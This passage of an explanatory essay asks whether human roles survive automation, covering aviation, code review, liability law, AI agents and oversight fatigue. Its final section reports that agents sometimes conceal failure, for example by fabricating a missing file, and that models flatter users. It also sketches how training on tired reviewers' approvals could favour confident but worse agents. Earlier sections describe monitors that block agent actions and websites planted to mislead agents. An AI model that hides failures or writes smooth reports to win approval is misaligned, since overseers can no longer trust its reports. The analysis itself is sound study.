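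Four of EASA's five concerns are that a pilot may faint, doze off, wake up confused or need the toilet. These are ways in which a person can become unavailable, so the study is weak proof that people must handle the unexpected. It does lend that argument some indirect support. A fainting pilot is a grave danger only if the aircraft can't be trusted to carry on without him, and EASA evidently thinks that today's aircraft can't. For now, a second pilot has to be on board to take over when the first can't continue.

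EASA hasn't ruled out change, but it wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology, including systems that monitor whether the crew are alert, on flights with two pilots first. In January 2025 it had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) notes that the result surprised nobody, since the agency had said months earlier that cockpits would have to change. By setting these conditions, EASA is treating the second pilot as necessary until something better is available.

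### Could the adaptive part be a machine?

To keep working rather than stop, the robotaxi and the airliner both need something that can adapt. The remaining claim is that only a person can do this.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, bears fairly directly on this question. It consists of games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When an AI model solves one, it has worked out unstated rules without a person's help, so at least that ability isn't exclusively human.

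But ARC-AGI-3 is very different from driving on a street. A wrong move hurts nobody, and the model doesn't have to respond to a waving police officer or a frightened passenger. Every task is a game, so a developer can prepare a model for games in general, and the model never faces an entirely different kind of event. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model is reliable enough for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week.

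The most important omission is the need to notice that the rules are unfamiliar. The player knows this from the start, whereas a car in traffic has to detect it for itself. Streetsblog USA cites a principle from AI research called "knowledge limits", under which a system should identify the situations it wasn't designed to handle reliably. A model might be very good at working out new rules and still drive into smoke because nothing prompted it to work them out. If an AI helper in a data centre saw only the cases that cars sent in, it would miss the rest, as Waymo's human agents do.

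A better test of the helper's job would use cases that helpers have handled. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and already trains agents on recordings of real events. It could give the same recordings to a model and count the mistakes that the model and the agents make.

A company would also have to check whether the helper model misreads the same scenes as the car. Suppose the car misreads one scene in 1,000 and the helper misreads one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same scene once in 100,000. If the helper misreads every scene that the car misreads, both are wrong once in 1,000, and the helper prevents none of the car's mistakes. People may have an advantage here that has little to do with intelligence, because they learned about the world differently from the car. Two AI systems trained on similar recordings might share their errors.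 Training the helper differently could reduce this risk, but the company would have to measure the overlap before relying on the helper.

The argument for a permanent human role therefore depends on its last step, and none of its sources argues that this step will always hold. Langlois says his conclusion doesn't rest on the limits of AI, Bradshaw and colleagues speak of the foreseeable future, and Mindell reports what had happened by 2015. Remote helpers are probably the most likely to be replaced, since they spend a few seconds interpreting a scene on a screen and send back advice that the car can reject. The people in the slower rows of the table look safer for now. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether a model could talk an angry police officer through a collision, or discover that a fleet which seemed to be driving normally couldn't recognise smoke.

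## Do costs and law push the last people out or keep them in?

Even if a machine could do a person's last task, the owner needs a reason to install it and the law has to allow it. The owner's reason often gets stronger as automation spreads, because automating each step changes what the remaining steps are worth.

### One slow step in ten

Suppose a job has ten steps, done one after another, and each takes a person an hour. A company automates nine of them with machines that are 100 times faster. Those nine steps now take 0.09 hours and the tenth still takes an hour, so the job takes 1.09 hours instead of ten. The job is about nine times faster, and the one human step takes up 92% of the time.

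Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If machines do a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p at 0.9 and s at 100, that is 9.2. Machines twice as fast would raise it only to 9.6, and infinitely fast ones to 10. Helping the person finish in half an hour would raise it to 17.

This makes it much more worthwhile to help the person in the tenth step, and also to remove them.

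| Steps automated | Hours per job | Speed compared with doing it all by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Only the tenth | 9.01 | 1.1 |
| The other nine | 1.09 | 9.2 |
| All ten | 0.10 | 100 |

Automating the tenth step makes the job 11% faster if the other nine are still manual, and 11 times as fast if they are already automated. Either way, the company saves 0.99 hours of human work per job, so the order matters only if the company can use the extra speed, for example by selling more or delivering sooner. Hiring several people to do the tenth step side by side would also shorten the queue, but it wouldn't change the labour cost of each job.

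### What happened when code became cheap

AI has recently made one step of software development much faster than the others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked developers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it joins the product. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Other things also changed over that period, and the study's main estimate is that AI use alone multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

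The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company responded by moving much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

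| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this rough calculation, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. But most of the additional reviews were approvals without comments, and the number of changes that no person looked at grew about ninefold. Reviewers at this company could have had more work than before even while the company was learning to manage without them.

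The change did no obvious harm. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of code changes than before. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so its gains are probably larger than average.

Other developers are also handing over some of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which only 1% of respondents had no experience reviewing with AI. Between 39% and 46% used it to write review comments with a person involved, and between 13% and 23% let it write them on its own. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of code may be one reason, but the survey can't establish this.

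In a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to see whether the extra code led to more finished software. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work for long periods on their own, developers recorded 180% more changes to code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for people to use.

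The study explains the shortfall with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, such as reviewing. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, it can't do so at all. The study's estimate is 0.25, which is low. If σ is the elasticity and human effort stays fixed, then even an unlimited supply of code can multiply a stage's output by at most

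(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which output at first rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. Suppose θ is 0.5. With σ at 0.25, the exponent is −1/3 and the limit is 1.26. Twice as much code would raise output by 21%, and infinitely more code would raise it by only 26%.

In the same model, this limit applies only while a person has to review the AI's output at that stage, and the company that He and colleagues studied was moving toward not needing that review. The bottleneck explains why AI has produced so few extra releases so far, but companies can respond by changing the stage that causes it.

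Removing every reviewer might still leave a bottleneck outside the company. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may have too little time to find and try them.

### When comparative advantage stops protecting people

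Because of comparative advantage, the remaining workers may keep some jobs even if computers do them better. In Simon's example, computers are better than people at both bookkeeping and dictation, but people still do the dictation because the computers' advantage is smaller there.

This protects the stenographer only if computer time is expensive enough. Suppose both kinds of worker earn $20 an hour. At Simon's speeds, 1,000 times a person's for bookkeeping and 100 times for dictation, an hour of computer time replaces $20,000 worth of bookkeeping or $2,000 worth of dictation. If that hour costs $5,000, the company will use it for the books and keep the stenographer, because replacing an hour of her work would cost $50. If the price falls to $1, replacing an hour of her work costs one cent. Her comparative advantage hasn't changed, but she would have to work for less than a cent an hour to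 keep her job.

Comparative advantage therefore protects a job only while machine time is scarce enough to be worth saving for other work. Langlois expected specialised machines to remain the economical choice, which would help keep people in flexible jobs. That becomes less likely if a company can use one AI model for bookkeeping, dictation and complaints at little extra cost.

The argument also assumes that a company can assign each task separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that these assignments affect each other when tasks follow one another and a person has to check AI output before passing it on to someone else. If AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the last, so a human step in the middle creates an extra check.

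Suppose a report needs three steps. AI gets the first and third right 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. Checking the AI's work takes ten minutes and catches any error, after which the AI starts again. A person can do the second step in eight minutes. If AI did only that step, checking would take 12.5 minutes on average (10 ÷ 0.8), so the person is the better choice.

For the whole report, if a person does the middle step, the company pays for 11.1 minutes of checking, eight minutes of work and another 11.1 minutes of checking, or about 30 minutes in total. If AI does all three steps, it succeeds 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), and checking takes about 15 minutes on average. The company therefore saves about half the human time by giving AI a step that the person does better. It would still save time if AI got the middle step right only half the time.

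These numbers are invented, but usage data are consistent with chaining. Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined records of what people use Anthropic's AI models for with the usual order of tasks in different kinds of work. People were more likely to give AI a step if they also gave it the neighbouring steps. A language model worked out the order of tasks for some of the data, but the pattern also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The pattern could also arise because neighbouring tasks resemble each other in ways the study didn't capture.

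A person who is better than a machine at one task may therefore still lose that task to the machine because of the tasks before and after it. In the example, someone still checks the final report, and whether that check can be removed depends on how much a mistake costs.

### The weak link

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production, the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the product however good the others are. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. The research review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's account of what this means for automation: when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

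Suppose a product takes ten steps to make and would sell for $100 if every step were perfect. A person does the last step with a quality of 0.95, and the best available machine does it with a quality of 0.90. The table shows what the person and the machine are each worth per item.

| Quality of each of the other nine steps | Extra value from keeping the person instead of the 0.90 machine | Extra value from replacing the person with a 0.99 machine |
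|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $1.94 | $1.55 |
| 0.99 | $4.57 | $3.65 |

When automation improves the other nine steps, the person doing the remaining one is worth more than twice as much to the company as before. A machine that outperforms the person would also be worth more than twice as much, so engineers have more than twice the incentive to build one. Once a machine matches the person's quality of 0.95, the person no longer has an advantage in quality, no matter how valuable the step is.

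People can also improve their own step when machines free up time for it. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. If a machine does some of them, the worker can concentrate on the rest and do them better, so labour income can rise while automation is partial. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and spends the time on strategy. He also warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict when full automation becomes credible, because the worker contributes more but the employer also has a better alternative to the worker.

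Under the O-ring model, companies have less reason to keep people if mistakes can be fixed. A company that can test its product cheaply and repeat a failed step may choose a fast machine over a careful person. It can also remove the part that causes trouble, as Tesla did with the fibreglass mats that its robot couldn't pick up.

Automation can eventually remove people from production even if human and machine tasks complement each other at every stage. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows this possibility in an economic model where machines become more productive as data accumulate. In the model, automation keeps spreading until production is "entirely capital driven". This result follows from the model's assumptions about learning, so it isn't evidence that real machines will get that far.

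### Who answers for the decision

One argument for keeping a person, however capable the machine, is that responsibility is a status, like holding an office. Whoever has it can be made to explain a decision, pay for the damage or accept punishment. A registrar can marry two people because he holds an office, which a bystander doesn't gain by learning to recite the same words. Likewise, the argument goes, a machine doesn't acquire responsibility by deciding more accurately than a person.

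The argument is persuasive that somebody must be accountable, but it does little to show how often that person has to act. A building's owner, for example, is accountable for every journey in its lifts without approving any of them. Who can be held accountable also depends on law, which already includes companies as well as people. Legislators could in principle let a machine hold money and pay compensation for damage. But punishing the machine would achieve little unless it cared about losing something, and somebody would still have chosen its purpose.

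Assigning responsibility to a person also doesn't guarantee that the right person has it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had shaped the situation they faced.

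A fair test is whether the person could have made a difference. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can intervene.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise a problem.
- **Self-control:** the overseer is in a fit state to act, for example not exhausted.
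- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do the job properly.

A job can fail this test just because the person doing it has too little time. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had given to 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to help design better interfaces, so they don't show how many errors people caught. But an examiner who signs off marks at that speed has little chance of knowing which to change, despite having full power to change them. If a student later proves that a mark was wrong, the university can blame the examiner.

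### Laws that require a person

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in areas such as hiring and education. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so in the terms of the boiler example, most high-risk systems need somebody on the loop rather than in it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

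The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret "effectively".

Other laws apply only when no person is involved. California's 2026 ban covers firing decisions made by AI alone, and some rights concerning automated decisions under the EU's data protection law apply only if a decision rests "solely on automated processing". An employer can easily satisfy a rule like this on paper by having a manager approve a list of dismissals without reading it.

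Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that such rules can give companies a reason to add a nominal human, because those data protection rights may no longer apply if a person has some part in the decision. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues also quote the researcher Ben Green, who says human oversight requirements let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm.

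A law can therefore keep people employed in a system while making them nearly useless to it. The reviewers at the software company were also becoming less useful, without any law, as they gave more approvals without comment. In both cases, the number of people involved would be a poor measure of how much human judgement remained.

Real human involvement can also reduce accuracy. Wilson and colleagues report a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved decisions, and pairs tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the person. As AI improves, requiring human review may therefore make more decisions worse. A legislator might reasonably accept some extra errors so that somebody can hear objections, but only if the reviewer has the time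 and power to act on them.

### Making companies pay for the errors

Liability rules strongly affect whether a human check is worth paying for. Suppose an automated system makes a mistake that causes $50,000 of damage once in every 10,000 decisions, an average of $5 per decision. A reviewer costs $3 per decision. If the company has to pay for all the damage, a reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes saves it $4.50 per decision and is worth keeping. A reviewer who catches 40% saves it only $2, so the company would spend less by removing the reviewer and paying for the mistakes.

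If the law instead excuses the company whenever a person has signed off, the company can avoid the whole $5 by paying $3 for a reviewer who catches nothing. It would then keep a useless reviewer, though with the same machine it would keep a good one under the first rule.

A company can be held liable without naming a person responsible for each decision, and it can insure itself against the cost. If insurers charge more for systems with bad records, owners have a reason to improve them. But a new system has no record on which to base the price. Losses may also arrive together, because a faulty software update could harm patients in every clinic that uses it on the same day, whereas a careless doctor harms only some of his own patients. An insurer might therefore require the company to install updates in a few places first, or refuse to cover the largest losses.

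Money is a poor remedy for some harms. Compensating a patient's family for a death doesn't undo it. If the expected damage is large enough or can't be repaired, a legislator may prefer a rule that prevents the decision to one that attaches a financial cost to it.

### Withdrawing the signature in stages

Utah is testing a way to remove human approval from individual medical decisions in stages. In January 2026 the state and the company Doctronic announced a trial in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for common medicines. Under the plan, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can issue renewals in that class without a doctor's approval. Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance that covers the software.

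Renewals suit this approach because a doctor has already chosen the medicine, which leaves the software a much narrower task than diagnosing a new patient. But 250 cases are too few to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1.2%, they would have about a 5% chance of getting that result. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would contain about 1,200 serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, doctors would need to check about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error.

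Auditors can make up for a short trial by continuing to check a random sample after the software starts working alone. If the software issues a million renewals a year and each takes a doctor two minutes to check, checking them all would take about 33,000 hours. Checking 30,000 would take 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one full-time job. If the number of renewals grew to ten million, a random sample of 30,000 would still estimate the overall error rate with nearly the same precision. Doctors would still be checking renewals, but the human time per renewal would fall to a tenth.

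Audits like this move the doctor from the loop that renews prescriptions to an outer loop that decides whether the software may continue. The company, rather than the doctor, becomes responsible for each patient's tablets. The sample can't shrink very far, however, because an average over all patients may hide a dangerous error that affects only people with failing kidneys. Auditors therefore need separate samples for groups like that. A major software update can also make the old results a poor guide to the new version.

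A patient who disagrees with a decision may still want to speak to somebody. If most patients are satisfied, hearing appeals takes far fewer people than reviewing every decision. The person who hears an appeal also needs the power to overturn the result, or the right to appeal becomes another sign-off that provides no real check.

The responsibility argument does not rule out replacing individual signatures with company liability, insurance, audits and appeals. How far this can go depends partly on whether auditors can tell a good decision from a bad one. They can check a prescription renewal against the patient's medical record and the medicine's known risks. An employee's dismissal is harder to audit because two experienced managers may see the same evidence and disagree about whether it was fair.

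## Are AI agents removing people from digital work?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. When a customer reports a broken export button, an agent can search the program's files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of what agents do through the company's public interface for developers, and no other field for more than a few per cent.

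### Where everything is software

Digital work is the easiest setting for removing human roles step by step, because the agent, its environment and the interface between them are all software. Locomotives couldn't cross rough ground until a railway company laid track, but a software company can change an agent's environment by editing a file, and every copy of the agent gets the new version at once.

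Digital tasks are also easy to practise. A developer can give an agent the same broken program a thousand times and count how often it finds the fault, whereas a robotaxi company can't send a car through the same junction a thousand times in identical traffic. The agent can work on a copy, which the developer throws away if the result is bad. Every step leaves a record, which gives engineers plenty of material for turning exceptions into fixes.

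Most digital tasks also allow a safe stop. An agent halfway through editing a document can wait until morning for an answer. But some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be undone. Anthropic sampled almost a million agent actions and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible.

Also, a company can only rewrite the surroundings it owns. Other people's websites change without notice, and some contain text planted to mislead agents. And the company can't determine what a customer wants by editing a file.

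### Four ways to connect an agent

Suppose a clerk types suppliers' invoices into an accounting program. The least disruptive way to automate her job is to have an agent operate the same program through its screen. The agent receives an image of the screen, chooses where to click or what to type, and receives a new image. Anthropic released a model that could do this in October 2024, and other developers followed. The method works even with an old program whose maker will never change it. But the agent has to navigate a layout designed for people, and it may make mistakes when an update moves a button or a pop-up covers one.

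A command interface designed for models lets an agent work without using the screen. Researchers at Princeton University released an early example, SWE-agent, in 2024, though it is now mainly of historical interest. A programmer's ordinary command line can flood a model with text, because displaying a file brings up the whole file. SWE-agent showed the model 100 lines at a time. It also rejected any edit that broke the grammar of the programming language and showed the model the error. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% of 300 real software faults with the new commands, compared with 11% with an ordinary command line. But the agent did worse with a search command that showed results one at a time than with no search command, because it tended to go through every result.

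Somebody still has to build commands like these for each program. If 20 makers of agents each connect their product to 50 services, they have to write 1,000 connections. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a shared standard that cuts this to 70, one for each agent and one for each service. A service that follows the standard supplies a list of the operations it offers and the inputs each one takes. The clerk's accounting program could offer an operation called "record invoice" that takes a supplier, an amount and a date, and an agent could use it without seeing the screen. This saves work for programmers as well as the clerk, but somebody still has to decide what the agent may do, such as whether it may record an invoice for a million pounds.

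Agents also lack what the clerk knows from experience, such as that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. Developers have begun to write this kind of knowledge down for models. Many software projects keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, with instructions on how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone, and some websites publish plain-text summaries for models to read. When an agent makes an avoidable mistake, a developer can add a line to the file, which takes far less work than retraining a driving system. The file helps only while somebody keeps it accurate, so a person still does a little of the clerk's job by editing it.

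### From approving to interrupting

By default, people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve each action before the agent takes it. They can also switch on full automatic approval, which takes them out of the loop and leaves them, at most, on the loop, supervising the agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by the 750th session. Part of the rise may reflect differences between users, since anyone who runs 750 sessions within a few months is a keen user and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

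Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that people who no longer approve each step are still watching. That is plausible, but users who approve each step can correct the agent by refusing a step, so some of the experienced users' interruptions may simply replace refusals.

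People often interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the person already had enough help. If experienced users' reasons match the average, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many mistakes they let through.

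The agent also stops on its own to consult the user, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for stopping and a possible way to avoid each.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What might make the stop unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Knowing the user's preferences |
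| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Direct access to tests and logs |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A fuller request |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | Permission given in advance |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | A rule about which actions need approval |

Better connections could eliminate the stops to request test results or access, which make up a third of the total. Nearly half of the stops are to offer a choice or clarify a vague request, and these depend on what the user wants. Fuller instructions would answer some of those questions in advance, but somebody has to write them. These shares are approximate because Claude sorted the stops and Anthropic's privacy rules kept its staff from checking the sessions by hand.

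Most work with agents still consists of short exchanges. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Through the public interface, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

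People are stepping in less often per session, at least at Anthropic, but they aren't necessarily spending less time working with agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it.

### Who leads inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and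 none had reached level 5.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. If the models overrated Claude's role equally in both months, the direction of the change would still be right. If they overrated it more in the later month, perhaps because the records were more polished, part of the measured growth would not be real. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure work done without people, because someone supervises every task at level 4.

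Machines have also taken over most of the routine monitoring. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the month's billion or more. A separate system examines the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so the reviewers see at most about one in a million. The researchers who start the agents presumably see many more. None of these figures measures how much the monitors miss.

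People may now be the slow step. Agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an October 2026 report on another of the company's studies. Eliminating that wait would make a session five times as fast, while infinitely fast agents would make it only 1.25 times as fast. An idle agent costs little, though, and it may be waiting because its user is at lunch or busy with another agent. In the same study, setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring, so some of the time that agents save goes into managing them.

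OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports comparable figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. How much work this leaves for people depends on how long each intervention takes. If an agent does a six-hour task and needs two five-minute corrections, the researcher spends ten minutes, less than 3% of the original time, but has to know the work well enough to make the right corrections.

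At OpenAI, the role of helping researchers with experiments that won't run seems to be disappearing. Several teams used to hold office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and as far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. This work suits an agent because a researcher can often tell quickly whether a crashed experiment is running again. High-level planning, by contrast, made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. People still decide which ideas to pursue and whether to pause or release a system.

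METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. After examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff between August and October 2026, it estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI's help with research. That does not mean the acceleration can sustain itself, and for now Anthropic's researchers use the models mostly as assistants, not replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

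### Research without a researcher

Figures from inside a company can't easily show what agents would achieve alone, because researchers are always there to help. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without that help. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, computing time for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

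The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers were poor. The authors gave the papers overall scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections, and criticized the dense writing, badly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, so a lack of ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. They rejected those directions after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours left and more than half of their model credit unspent.

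The agents also had plenty of warning. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and not one review recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The system could detect that the research was failing, but nothing in it turned the bad reviews into a decision to start again. A human supervisor might only have needed to tell the agents to start again, or might also have had to supply a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues tested only unsupervised agents, so their results can't show how much help would have been enough.

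Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same faults appeared. The researchers plan to try newer models on more papers.

Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. The same post compares agents with employees gaining experience. A beginner is told to fix the export button, a more experienced employee has to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior employee decides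 what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short in choosing goals.

Each stage in that career includes the work of the one before, and its results take longer to check. A test can show within seconds that the export button works. Finding out whether the team built the right thing may take months of watching what customers do, and an agent can't learn much by trial and error when each trial takes that long. If this explains the pattern, cheaper and faster ways of judging results would remove more of the remaining human work than better coding would.

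### Does overseeing agents wear out the overseer?

As more of people's work becomes supervision, it matters more whether they stay good at it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take Bainbridge's argument about operators who only watch and apply it to AI agents, concluding that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that somebody has to follow an agent while it works, because developers can't list every sequence of actions in advance and the finished product may not reveal what went wrong. The overseer therefore faces a long, fast stream of plans, actions and explanations, broken up by requests for approval. After enough requests, people stop reading closely before they approve. Their skill at the underlying work also fades, as Bainbridge warned. Beginners may never acquire that skill, and may get fewer chances to try. Business Today reports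 that junior technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%.

Some of this has been observed directly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. It includes people's own reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, so the claim that supervision itself causes the loss is partly an inference. The colonoscopy studies measured skill more directly, but their results were mixed.

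Anthropic's figures show that experienced users interrupt agents more often than less experienced users do. This suggests that supervision doesn't simply make people passive, but users could interrupt often and still miss important mistakes.

The most worrying part of the argument is a conjecture about what Mitchell and colleagues call a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback. If they count a tired person's approval as evidence of good work, training will favour what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People then look even less closely, so their next approvals are even weaker evidence of good work.

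A small example shows when this would happen. Suppose one version of an agent does 90% of its tasks properly and flags uncertainty in its reports, while another does 80% properly and writes smooth, confident reports. Attentive reviewers approve only work that was done properly. Tired reviewers approve 75% of the reports that flag uncertainty and 95% of the confident ones, whatever the quality of the work.

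| Share of reviews by tired people | Approval of the better agent | Approval of the smoother agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| One third | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 82.5% | 87.5% |

Once more than a third of the reviews come from tired people, training on approvals favours the worse agent. These numbers are invented, but several parts of the loop are real. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal failure, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't find. They present no measurement of the whole loop, from a tired overseer to a worse model.

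A developer can also break the loop by training on whether the work succeeded, where a test can establish that. Mitchell and colleagues observe that companies increasingly replace human feedback with AI feedback, which they regard as a further loss of human correction. AI feedback would also make approvals by tired reviewers matter less, although an AI judge may be just as likely to favor a smooth report.

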